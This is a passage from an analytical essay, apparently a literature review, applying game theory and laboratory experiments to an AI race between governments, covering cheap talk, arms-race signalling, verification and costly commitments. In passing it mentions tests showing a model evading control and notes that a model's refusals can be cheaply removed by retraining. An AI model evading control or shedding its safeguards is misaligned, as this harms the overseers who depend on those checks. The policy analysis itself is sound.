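Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider sides that remember only the most recent act, in which case conflict comes and goes. After enough time, a side realises that almost any two sides would have stumbled into conflict by now, so the conflict is weak evidence about its rival, and it tries peace again. With the numbers above, this happens every 4 periods, and two normal sides spend about 23 per cent of periods in some conflict. If misreadings are ten times rarer, each one damages trust more and the sides try again only every 30 periods,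 so the share of periods with conflict falls only to 14 per cent. Even rarer misreadings never bring it below about 13 per cent.

Better surveillance of a rival's AI programme may therefore reduce conflict less than hoped if governments keep their conclusions to themselves. It would help if each government knew what the other thought it had seen, though a rival might not report that honestly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The US and Chinese governments both knew the facts of the visit, but most Americans saw it as consistent with existing policy, while China saw it as a serious escalation.

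The permanent trap depends on strong assumptions. One is that each side cares only about the current period, so neither will take the short-term loss that a patient government might accept to test its rival's intentions.

### Waiting for more evidence

Evidence about AI takes time to gather, and a government that waits for it may lose the race. In real options theory, which studies investments that can be made now or later, greater uncertainty usually makes waiting more valuable. Tan argues that the fear of a rival moving first removes this value in the AI race.

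In Tan's model, the first state to deploy artificial general intelligence gets a prize V if the system is safe, at a cost of I. If the system isn't safe, both states suffer a catastrophe with a payoff of −D. The chance that it is safe, p, rises with the time spent on research. At a learning rate of 0.5 a year, for example, p is 39 per cent after one year and 86 per cent after four.

If the loser gets no share of the prize, the state that deploys first gets pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the other gets −(1 − p)D. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so being first is better whenever pV exceeds I, however large D is. With p = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 100, a state would rather be first if the prize is above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because states race there even though they expect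 to lose by it.

Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. The disaster might convince both states that D is 1,000 instead of 100, but the prize at which they start racing would still be 1.25. It could even speed up the race, because the more both states fear a catastrophe, the more each wants to prevent the other from causing it. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 79 per cent, then at D = 100 that one-point difference is enough to make being first worthwhile for any prize.

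Tan's argument compares being first with being second but leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. With a prize of 10, the first state gets −13 and the second gets −20, but each gets 0 if both wait and nothing happens. A state that expects its rival to wait therefore does better by waiting too, so both waiting and both racing can be equilibria.

A warning can then matter. Suppose each state is equally likely to be first if both try to deploy. With D = 100, a state should wait if it thinks there is more than about a 21 per cent chance that its rival will wait. With D = 1,000, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore makes waiting much easier to sustain. But waiting is never the best reply to a rival that is certain to deploy, so, as in RAND's game, no evidence of danger can rule out racing altogether.

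The warning could also change the estimate of p, the chance of safety. If it lowered p from 80 to 40 per cent, even Tan's own threshold for racing would double, from 1.25 to 2.5. The effect of a disaster therefore depends on what governments learn from it as well as on how bad it is.

Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs. If the loser were guaranteed a quarter of the prize, the racing threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2.5, and if the two states shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to be first. Making the first state privately liable for a catastrophe would also help, because the two would no longer bear the same loss. Reliable monitoring would let a state slow down while its rival was far behind, but it could trigger a rush once the two were close, because the trailing state could see that it was about to lose.

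### News about who is ahead

Evidence about AI often reveals both how dangerous and how capable a country's systems are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager ask whether a race is safer when each state knows how capable its rival is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states competing to develop a powerful technology. Each state chooses how much of its effort to put into safety, and more safety slows its development. The winner then uses the technology, which may cause a disaster that harms both states. The researchers compare three cases: neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each knows only its own, and each knows both.

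Making capabilities public can increase or reduce safety, depending on how close the states are. If they learn that they are far apart, the one behind has little hope of catching up, so the leader can be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead.

Whether public or private knowledge of capability is more dangerous depends on how decisive a small lead is. When even the smallest lead guarantees victory, public knowledge can be more dangerous. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster is then the gap in capability divided by a measure of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.09 gives a 10 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and a gap of 0.9 or more removes the risk. When luck plays a larger part, a state gains less by cutting safety, and public knowledge is safer. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability,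 because a state that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to gamble.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with earlier races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Unlike the boast, the launch of Sputnik the same year proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in satellites, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.

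These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they are a weak test of the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and the missile race also involved deliberate exaggeration, which the model leaves out.

Governments could learn about both danger and capability from a single published test. Suppose the test raises both governments' estimates of the danger from 6 to 8 but also shows that their AI programmes are almost level. If each now fears losing 14 instead of 10 by being left behind, the level of danger above which restraint is the better choice at even odds rises from 7 to 9. Racing is then still the less risky choice for both, even though both now think AI is more dangerous. If the report had described the model's failures without showing how capable it was, the threshold would have stayed at 7 and restraint would have become the less risky choice.

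## Would telling each other about the danger help?

Two governments with very accurate private estimates both race at a danger of 6, although each would be better off by 12 if both held back. To try to avoid this, a government could share its evidence about the danger, reveal what it intends to do, or change the payoffs, for example by accepting a penalty for racing.

Sharing evidence would help if both sides were honest. Suppose σ = 1, one government has a signal of 6 and the other has a signal of 5, and each reports its number truthfully. Both now estimate the danger at 5.5, and that estimate is common knowledge. Neither has to worry that the other saw a signal below 4, so they can safely restrain together. They could still race together, because honest reports restore both equilibria of the middle range.

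### Why a warning does not prove itself

A government may have reason to lie. Suppose it has a signal of 2 and its rival has a signal of 4. Honest reports would give a shared estimate of 3, and both would race and get −6. If the government claims to have seen 8 and its rival believes it, the rival will put the danger at 6 and may restrain. The government can then race alone and get 1.

This temptation doesn't depend on the particular numbers. At a danger of 6, a rival's restraint raises a government's payoff from −16 to 0 if the government restrains, and from −12 to −2 if it races. Whether a government plans to restrain or race, it therefore wants its rival to restrain, and it would say that it has seen alarming evidence and intends to hold back.

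Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, sets out an example that Aumann (1990) used to argue against relying on it in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*. Two players get 9 each if both choose B and 7 each if both choose A. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 8 and the other gets 0. A player who intends to choose A still prefers the other to choose B, because A then earns 8 instead of 7. Both players would therefore promise B whatever they intended, so Aumann concluded that an agreement on B "conveys no information about what the players will do".

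The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talk would work anyway. A promise to restrain at a danger of 6 is what they call self-committing, because a government does best to keep it if the rival believes it and restrains. But the promise is not self-signalling, because a government that planned to race would make it too. Farrell thought the order of decisions might matter, with Aumann's criticism compelling if a player chooses an action before a message and less clear if the message comes first. A government that has already funded a crash programme when talks begin has chosen its action first.

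### How a small chance of hostility makes an arms race certain

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how cheap talk can work even though each side wants the other to disarm. In the model, two players each decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A player that builds pays a cost, c, which only that player knows, and gains μ (mu) if the other has not built. A player that does not build loses d if the other does. The two costs are independent, so a player can't infer the other's cost from its own.

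In an invented example, c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, μ is 1 and d is 150. Only one player in a hundred has a c below 1 and so builds regardless of what the other does. The rest would rather that neither side built, and would build only out of fear.

A player that sees a chance p of the other building should build if its own cost is below (1 − p)μ + pd. If p is 1 per cent, this cutoff is about 2.5. But then 2.5 per cent of players build, which raises the cutoff to 4.7. It keeps rising, to 8.0, 12.9 and 20.3, and passes 100 four steps later. Every player then builds, although in 98 per cent of pairs both would have preferred that neither did.

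Fear spread in the same way when governments differed in how much they minded the danger of AI, but a quarter of those governments were sure to race. Baliga and Sjöström show that fear can spread even when that share is tiny. An arms race is certain if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the chance that a player's cost is below c. They call this the multiplier condition. If players with low costs are rare enough, the condition fails and the fear can stop spreading.

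### What the cheap-talk equilibrium looks like

Suppose the two players each announce "Hawk" or "Dove" before they choose. The simplest arrangement is for aggressive players to say Hawk and peaceful ones to say Dove, but an aggressive player would do better to pose as a dove unless doves faced an arms race as well. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under this arrangement an arms race is certain, whatever the players announce.

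Their solution divides the players into three groups. With the numbers above, very tough players have costs below about 10.2, fairly tough players have costs from there to 18.2, and normal players have higher costs. Very tough and normal players say Dove, and fairly tough players say Hawk.

If both say Hawk, neither builds, because the messages show that neither is committed to arming. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both build. If both say Dove, normal players don't build but very tough ones do.

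The table shows what one player from each group could expect from each plan. None of them gains by copying another group.

| Player | Say Dove, then build | Say Dove, then build only if the other says Hawk | Say Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough, cost 5 | **−4.2** | −15.7 | −4.6 |
| Fairly tough, cost 15 | −14.2 | −16.5 | **−13.8** |
| Normal, cost 50 | −49.2 | **−19.3** | −46.0 |

The very tough player poses as a dove because this gives it an 82 per cent chance of building against an unarmed opponent. The normal player says Dove because it strongly dislikes building and would probably have to build after saying Hawk. It accepts a 10 per cent chance of meeting a very tough player and losing 150. The fairly tough player finds that gamble too risky, since building would lower its payoff by only 15. It says Hawk because it cares most about knowing what the other player will do, and saying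 Hawk settles that. It then holds back against another fairly tough player and builds against everyone else.

Fear stops spreading when the fairly tough players identify themselves. After two Dove messages, each player sees an 11 per cent chance that the other is very tough and will build. That risk justifies building only at a cost below 17.5, and every normal player's cost is above 18.2, so none of them builds. If the fairly tough players had also sent the Dove message and then built, the cutoff would have been about 28, and the fear would have kept spreading.

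Talking raises the chance that neither side builds from zero to about 68 per cent. With talk, both build in 16 per cent of cases and one builds alone in 17 per cent. If only one player in ten thousand is a committed armer (μ = 0.01), the chance that neither builds rises to 96 per cent.

This is only one possible outcome of talks. The players could also ignore all messages, or they could reach a second informative equilibrium in which they avoid the arms race only about half the time. Normal players also can't avoid being exploited occasionally. Baliga and Sjöström give the 1935 naval agreement as an example of a false dove. Hitler signed it, agreeing to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, without intending to keep it. The 1963 test ban treaty may have involved sincere doves on both sides.

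Talk by a third party can make things worse. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) add an extremist who wants his own country to be aggressive and knows how close its leader is to aggression. The extremist speaks out only when a provocation will push the leader into aggression. The other side hears it and becomes more hostile, so the leader does too. Even the extremist's silence is bad for peace, because it could mean the leader needs no encouragement. Neither side can safely ignore him, because each expects the other to react. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000.

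### Why talk may fail when the danger is shared

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, players are unsure about each other's costs. Cheap talk looks much weaker in the restraint game, where governments are unsure about a danger they share.

In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013), two countries play either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on whether military technology favours attack or defence. Each country observes this with a small error. In the stag hunt, defecting is the less risky choice, and cooperation is never dominant, as if the danger in the restraint game could never exceed 7. Elimination then starts from the lower end and never stops, so both countries defect at every signal, even when each is certain that the other would return its cooperation.

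Acharya and Ramsay then let the countries talk. Consider the country with the lowest signal at which anyone would cooperate after some exchange of messages. A country with a slightly lower signal will defect but wants its rival to cooperate, so it sends whichever message is most persuasive. The first country knows this, so when it receives that message, it thinks the sender is too likely to defect and defects too.

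They prove three results of this kind:

- In a version close to the e-mail game, no set of messages produces any cooperation.
- In versions with small continuous errors, talk by one side fails however long its list of possible messages, as long as the list is finite.
- If both sides can talk but each has only two messages, talk fails when cooperating with a cooperative rival is only slightly better than exploiting it. With the restraint game's payoffs, their sufficient condition covers stag hunts with a danger below 4.75.

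They leave open whether richer conversations could succeed.

Acharya and Ramsay attribute the difference from the earlier result to how the players' incentives vary. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fairly tough players set themselves apart through their messages because they value certainty more than either tougher or less tough players do. When countries differ only in their readings of a shared fact, those with similar readings have nearly the same incentives, and the less trustworthy one can always copy the other's message. But Acharya and Ramsay note that Baliga and Stephen Morris constructed an example in which one player's messages help even though the two players' private information is correlated.

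Whether talk helps also depends on whether a player can gain by lying. In the investment game, an investor who stays out gets 0 whatever the other does, so a false promise to invest gains nothing. In the restraint game, a government that falsely promises restraint can gain a lead. Acharya and Ramsay find that talk can restore cooperation in some versions of their game if a defector no longer benefits from its rival's cooperation. In *Communication In Global Games*, Avoyan (2018) studies four forms of communication and concludes that in theory they all improve welfare equally, by reducing mismatches and letting players choose the better equilibrium.

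None of these models matches the restraint game, in which the danger is shared, a government can gain by making false promises, and restraint is dominant when the danger is above 10. Governments are also probably unsure both how dangerous AI is and how much the other side wants to win. Baliga and Sjöström's result suggests that talks could help with doubts about the other side's motives if committed racers are rare. Acharya and Ramsay's results suggest that unsupported statements about test results would help much less. Neither kind of talk helps when the danger is below 4, because racing is then dominant.

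### Evidence that a rival can check

If a government lets its rival's experts repeat a test, the rival doesn't have to take the government's word for the result. Baliga and Sjöström call such information hard, because nobody can fake it, and call statements about one's own preferences soft.

Governments can have reason to reveal hard evidence even when they don't have to. Suppose each government is known to have one test result, and can show it or stay silent. A government with a result of 9 will show it, to alarm its rival. Silence then suggests a lower result, so a government with an 8 does better to show its result too, and then so does one with a 7. In the end, only a government with the most reassuring result has no reason to show it, and its rival can infer that result from its silence. The same incentive to exaggerate that makes cheap talk unreliable leads governments to volunteer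 evidence that their rivals can check.

This reasoning fails if the rival doesn't know whether a test took place, or if a government can run twenty tests and show only the worst result. It also fails if a government stays silent to hide its position in the race, since a test that shows how a model evades control may also show how capable the model is. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in 2026 will therefore be more useful if it carries evidence that the other side can check.

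Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms inspections shows how openness can backfire. A large country must decide whether to attack a small one that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction. Weapons would deter a greedy attacker but provoke a fearful one. If the small country knows which type it faces, it discloses whether it has weapons when doing so would prevent an attack, so the large country can again infer the truth from its silence.

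If a country does not know whether its rival is greedy or fearful, ambiguity may be its best protection. Suppose a greedy rival attacks when it sees less than a 30 per cent chance that the country is armed, and a fearful one attacks when it sees more than a 60 per cent chance. A country whose weapons programme has a 40 per cent chance of success can then stay safe from both by saying nothing. If inspectors publish the result, a fearful rival will attack if the programme succeeded, and a greedy one will attack if it failed. A government lagging in AI could face a similar problem if showing weakness would invite one type of rival to exploit it and showing strength would lead another to sabotage its work.

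### Checking what a rival does

Even if the governments share evidence about the danger, both equilibria remain possible when the danger is between 4 and 10. Each government may also doubt that its rival is actually holding back, and verifying the rival's conduct addresses that doubt.

Suppose that a government that restrains has a chance v of detecting a racing rival early enough to join the race on equal terms. If it does, both get −2θ, as in any joint race. This possibility makes restraint less risky and racing alone less rewarding. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or restrain does equally well from either action when θ = 7(1 − v). If verification works half the time, the cutoff falls from 7 to 3.5. Unlike a promise, verification lowers the cutoff even if neither government trusts what the other says. False alarms would reduce this benefit, as they do with threats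 of sabotage.

The practical difficulty is proving that something does not exist. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a country would have to show that its known AI systems lack certain abilities or inclinations, and that it has no secret systems. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country. Even a model that passed inspection might not stay safe, since anyone with access to its parameters can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

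### Promises that cost something

Patell and Guest discuss restraint in using powerful AI rather than in developing it. They suppose the United States might build AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way in every area of power. Other countries might start a preventive war if they feared for their survival, so the United States would need to convince them that it would not use its advantage to threaten their existence. Patell and Guest regard private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, useful mainly for preparing and monitoring stronger commitments.

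They compare four costs that a state could accept to make its promise believable.

| Type of cost | When the state bears it | Example | Can it make the promise credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
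| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | No |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets held in escrow | Yes, on the same condition as tying hands |

In their model, the state is either restrained or aggressive, and only the state knows which. Suppose that an aggressive state would gain 50 by exploiting its advantage, and that each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the war and later gain 50. An aggressive state would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so accepting it doesn't show that a state is restrained. A penalty of 50 for breaking a promise not to exploit the advantage would stop both types from exploiting it, though it wouldn't reveal which type the state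 is.

Patell and Guest see two reasons why even this may be hard. A state that dominates the world may no longer care about its reputation or about sums that seem large today, so the penalty would have to be enormous. The state's intentions may also change. If the rival would lose 100 by being exploited and 20 in a preventive war, it will hold off only if it thinks the chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive is at most 20 per cent. But rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible at all. If they think the chance that it is possible is only 40 per cent, they can tolerate a 50 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it.

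In the restraint game, a penalty of 2 for racing, whatever the rival does, lowers both g and l by 2. If both governments accept the penalty, the cutoff falls from 7 to 5. If only one accepts it, the shared cutoff still falls to 6, because the other government has less reason to fear that its rival will race.

A sunk cost can also work here. Suppose that θ reflects a government's own view of the danger, and that its rival does not know this view. The rival will restrain if it sees the government bear some cost, and otherwise both will race. Winning the rival's restraint is worth 4 + θ to a government that will race anyway, and 2θ to one that will restrain in return. Both amounts are 8 when θ is 4, and racing is dominant below that point. A cost of 8 is therefore worth bearing only for governments that would restrain in return. Sunk costs fail in Patell and Guest's model because the aggressive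 state gains most from being trusted, whereas here the restrained one does. But at a danger of 6, a government that bears this cost ends up with −8, which is better than the −12 of a joint race but much worse than the 0 it would get if its rival believed it without the signal.

### When a policy is itself news

In these calculations, a penalty only changes the payoffs. But a rival will also ask why the government introduced it.

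*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies this problem in an attack on a regime, such as a currency peg. Raising the cost of attacking from 0.3 to 0.4 should save pegs with a strength between 0.6 and 0.7, provided speculators learn nothing from the increase. In the model, however, a policy maker who knows the regime's strength decides whether to raise the cost, and doing so is expensive. It isn't worth paying to defend a regime that is very weak or one strong enough to survive without help, so a policy maker who intervenes reveals that the regime is somewhere in between.

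Speculators can react to this news in more than one way, and policy makers' responses make each reaction the right one. If speculators attack just as readily after an increase, no policy maker will make one, and regimes weaker than 0.7 fall. If they stay out after an increase to a particular level, policy makers who need that level will choose it. If that increase costs them 0.5, only regimes weaker than 0.5 fall. So there is no longer a single outcome, even though every speculator has accurate private information, and this can happen even if they see the policy imprecisely.

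This result depends on many speculators having to coordinate. With one large speculator, a single outcome would remain as the errors vanished. The result therefore applies more directly to a pause with many members than to one between two governments. A leading state might subsidise membership to cut the cost of joining from 0.3 to 0.2, which should let the pause hold when it needs up to 80 per cent of the parties instead of 70. But the parties might take the subsidy as a sign that the leader doubts the pause will hold, and stay out.

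Between two governments, a policy can still change what each believes about the other. A penalty of 2 for racing alone, for example, lowers the cutoff to 6 only if each government still sees a 50% chance that its rival is less alarmed than it is. If each instead takes the other's penalty as a sign that the other had been close to racing, and raises that estimate to 75%, the cutoff with g at 2 becomes 2 + 8 × 0.75 = 8. The penalty then makes restraint less likely.

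## Do people behave as the theory predicts?

In theory, two governments with accurate private estimates switch from racing to restraint at a danger of 7, and even tiny errors in those estimates rule out every other cutoff. Economists have paid students to play similar games. Most players use cutoffs, but they often cooperate more readily than the theory predicts, and private errors usually change their behaviour less than it predicts.

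### A currency attack in the laboratory

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) turned the currency attack into a game for groups of 15. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), gives the results in full. The 345 participants were mostly business and economics students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Average earnings ranged from about €14 to €22 across sessions.

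Each student chose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action paid a fixed amount, either 20 or 50 points. The risky action paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number from 10 to 90, and a higher Y reduced the number of students needed. In the harder of two versions, a Y of 40 required 10 of the 15 students and a Y of 60 required only 5. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions. In the other 12, each student saw only a private signal that could differ from Y by up to 10.

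The risky action represents restraint, because it pays only if enough others take it and becomes more attractive as the signal rises. A lower threshold therefore means more cooperation. If the members of a group trusted each other completely, they would take the risky action whenever Y was above the safe payoff.

| Safe payoff | Version | Threshold with complete trust | Predicted with private signals | Observed with private signals | Observed when everyone saw Y |
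|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Easier | 20 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | Harder | 20 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | Easier | 50 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | Harder | 50 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

Students made a choice in each of ten situations per round, so Heinemann and colleagues could check whether each student followed a threshold. In 92 per cent of cases, the ten choices were consistent with a threshold and included no action that was certain to be worse than the alternative. Even in the first round, about 11 of the 15 players in a typical group met both conditions.

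The thresholds match the theory only partly. With private signals, the predictions were close when the safe payoff was 20, but when it was 50, students took the risky action at much lower signals than predicted. Thresholds still usually moved in the predicted direction. They were always higher when the safe action paid more. They were also higher when success required more players, except that they barely differed when everyone saw Y and the safe payoff was 50. If students had completely trusted each other to take the risky action, the number of players required would not have mattered, so they were allowing for the risk that others would hold back.

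Behaviour departs most from the theory when everyone sees Y. Thresholds varied about as little between groups with this public information as between groups with private signals, even though the theory allows many thresholds when Y is public. Public information also made cooperation slightly easier, lowering the level of Y at which the risky action began to succeed by about 2.5 points on a scale of 80. The theory's prediction jumps when signals go from having no error to having a tiny one, but Heinemann and colleagues suspect that behaviour changes smoothly.

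Students who saw Y acted roughly as if each of the others had a two-thirds chance of taking the risky action. Heinemann and colleagues found this figure by fitting it to the data, so it still needs a separate test. At a safe payoff of 20, students who had already played with a safe payoff of 50 used thresholds about 5 points lower than students who started at 20. The experienced students may have learned to trust the group after seeing it cooperate at values of Y just above 50.

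### Learning to play safe

Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007), in *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, tested a two-player game closer to Carlsson and van Damme's. They ran 11 sessions in Barcelona with 16 students each. Every student played 50 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner.

The safe action paid X whatever the partner did. The risky action paid 80 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. X was equally likely to be 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. In some sessions both players saw X, and in others each received one of five private signals that narrowed X down to two or three values.

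With private signals, four rounds of elimination show that, in theory, both players should play safe whatever their signals. Even a player with the lowest signal should accept about 54 points on average, although both players could have had 80 by taking the risk.

Students took about 30 rounds to reach the predicted pattern. Those with the lowest private signal took the risky action 33 per cent of the time over all 50 rounds, but only 12 per cent of the time in the last few. When both players could see that X was 50, they took the risky action 62 per cent of the time, and most groups never settled on playing safe. Private signals therefore made a large difference in this game, but only after practice. They made no significant difference in the first five rounds.

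The students' written comments gave no sign that they had worked through the elimination. They seem to have learned to avoid the risky action after earning nothing from it.

Cabrales and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of the game in which mistakes lost players fewer points. When X was 50 in the original game, playing safe was better by 50 points against a partner who played safe and worse by 30 against one who took the risk. The new version cut these differences to 20 and 12 points in the corresponding case. A player still needed to be 62.5 per cent confident that the partner would take the risk before taking it too, so the theory predicts the same behaviour in both versions. But with the weaker incentives, only four of the eight groups with private signals learned to play safe at the lowest signal. Two settled on taking the risk, and two were still divided after 50 rounds.

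### More accurate signals, more trust

Szkup and Trevino (2020) challenge the theory most directly in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. When they varied the size of the error in players' signals, thresholds moved in the opposite direction from the prediction.

The 202 participants were New York University undergraduates, who earned $30 on average. Each played 50 rounds with the same partner. The risky action cost 18 points and won a prize if both players chose it, or if the prize was at least 100. The safe action paid 0. The prize varied from round to round, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. Two players who trusted each other completely would take the risk whenever the prize was above 18, while the risk-dominant threshold is 36.

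Players with very accurate signals should therefore use a threshold close to 36. The less accurate their signals are, the more players should rely on their shared knowledge that the prize is usually well above 18. This knowledge should make each player more willing to cooperate, as an alarming public estimate does in the restraint game, so the predicted threshold falls as the error grows.

| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed when students also stated their beliefs |
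|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several possible | 22.1 | Not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

About 93 per cent of students with private signals used thresholds. But they cooperated much more than predicted when their signals were most accurate, and much less when their signals were least accurate. Students whose signals had an error of 1 earned 46 per cent more than they would have by following the theory, while those whose signals had an error of 20 earned about 5 per cent less.

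In some sessions, Szkup and Trevino also paid students to estimate the prize and the chance that their partner would take the risk. Students estimated the prize fairly accurately. They were more confident in their partners than the theory predicts when signals were accurate, and less confident when signals were poor. Szkup and Trevino describe this as optimism and pessimism, but the students' estimates were close to how often their partners actually took the risk.

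The theory depends on players at the threshold seeing even odds that their partner will cooperate, but these results suggest that this can be a poor description of real players. A student who switches at 27.6 with an error of 1 acts as if the partner has about a 64 per cent chance of cooperating. In the restraint game, that much confidence in a rival would lower the cutoff from 7 to about 6.2. The threshold of 19.2 implies about 92 per cent confidence, which would lower the cutoff to about 4.5.

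In a companion experiment, *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let players choose how accurate their signals would be. Those who chose more accurate signals again set lower thresholds than predicted, and those who chose less accurate ones set higher thresholds.

Accurate private signals encouraged trust here, whereas students in Barcelona learned to play safe. The difference may come from what players experienced. The prize here was above 36 about 61 per cent of the time, so pairs had many chances to see cooperation succeed. In the Barcelona game, the risk was never worth taking at high signals, and students who tried it often earned nothing. Playing with the same partner throughout probably does not explain the difference, because Szkup and Trevino found similar cooperation when they changed partners every round.

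### A catastrophe with an uncertain trigger

In the restraint game, each racing government adds a certain amount of expected harm. AI might instead become catastrophic only beyond some threshold of capability, and nobody may know where that threshold is. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments on this kind of problem with climate change in mind. Their experiments are not global games, because the players all knew the same range in which the threshold lay and had no private signals of where it was.

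In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

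Cooperation broke down only when the trigger was uncertain. Eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe when the trigger was known to be 150 chips, and all ten did when the trigger was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the loss was known but the trigger could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group eliminated the risk, and the average contribution was only 77 chips.

This happens because an uncertain trigger weakens each player's incentive to contribute. If the trigger is known and the group is one chip short, that chip saves its buyer €15. If the trigger could be anywhere in a range of 100, one more chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, but an expensive chip costs €1, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. An expensive chip is worth buying only if 15 divided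 by the width of the range is at least 0.95, so the range can be no wider than about 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this dividing line with 500 students.

| Possible trigger | Width of range | Prediction | Groups that ruled out catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
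| 150 | 0 | Success possible | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Success possible | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | Failure | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed close to where the theory predicted. The rows for the known trigger and the widest range are probably not a replication of the 2012 results, because the figures match so closely that they appear to come from the same sessions. The decline in kept promises also fits the theory of cheap talk. Keeping a pledge was a player's best choice when the trigger was known and others believed and matched the pledge. Players facing a very uncertain trigger made pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

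*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a newer experiment on whether a warning during the game can restore cooperation. The experiment recruited 240 people at an Australian university to play in groups of six. Each had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of what they had left.

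Some groups knew that the trigger was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, an unexpected public warning narrowed the range for some of these less informed groups.

| What groups knew about the trigger | Average total contribution | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
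| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrower warning significantly raised contributions in the second half. The rise from 30 to 70 per cent of groups is large but not statistically significant, because there were only ten groups in each row. Just two of the ten groups with the narrower warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that warnings can help but may not be enough alone.

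If AI has a trigger of this kind, research showing that a catastrophe would be even worse than expected may do little to increase cooperation. Evidence showing which level of capability is dangerous would help more, but only if it is precise and both governments accept it.

### Investors who fear each other's withdrawals

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what each person privately believes, so they look for patterns that the theory implies. One such pattern appears in mutual funds. When investors withdraw money, the fund has to sell assets, and the investors who stay bear most of the cost. This cost is higher if the assets are illiquid (hard to sell quickly at a good price), so an investor in such a fund has more reason to leave if others are likely to leave.

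*Payoff complementarities and financial fragility* (Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, 2010) found that poor performance led to larger withdrawals from funds with illiquid assets than from funds with liquid ones. This pattern disappeared in funds owned mostly by large investors. A large investor bears more of the cost of its own withdrawal and has fewer other investors whose withdrawals it must worry about. Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017) found a similar link between illiquid assets and withdrawals in corporate bond funds, and the link was stronger when the whole market was illiquid.

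These studies involve real money and experienced investors, and they support the idea that people act partly on what they expect others to do. They provide less evidence about private signals, because a fund's past performance is public. The data also do not show whether investors use a single threshold or what they believe about each other's information.

### People and language models in an AI race

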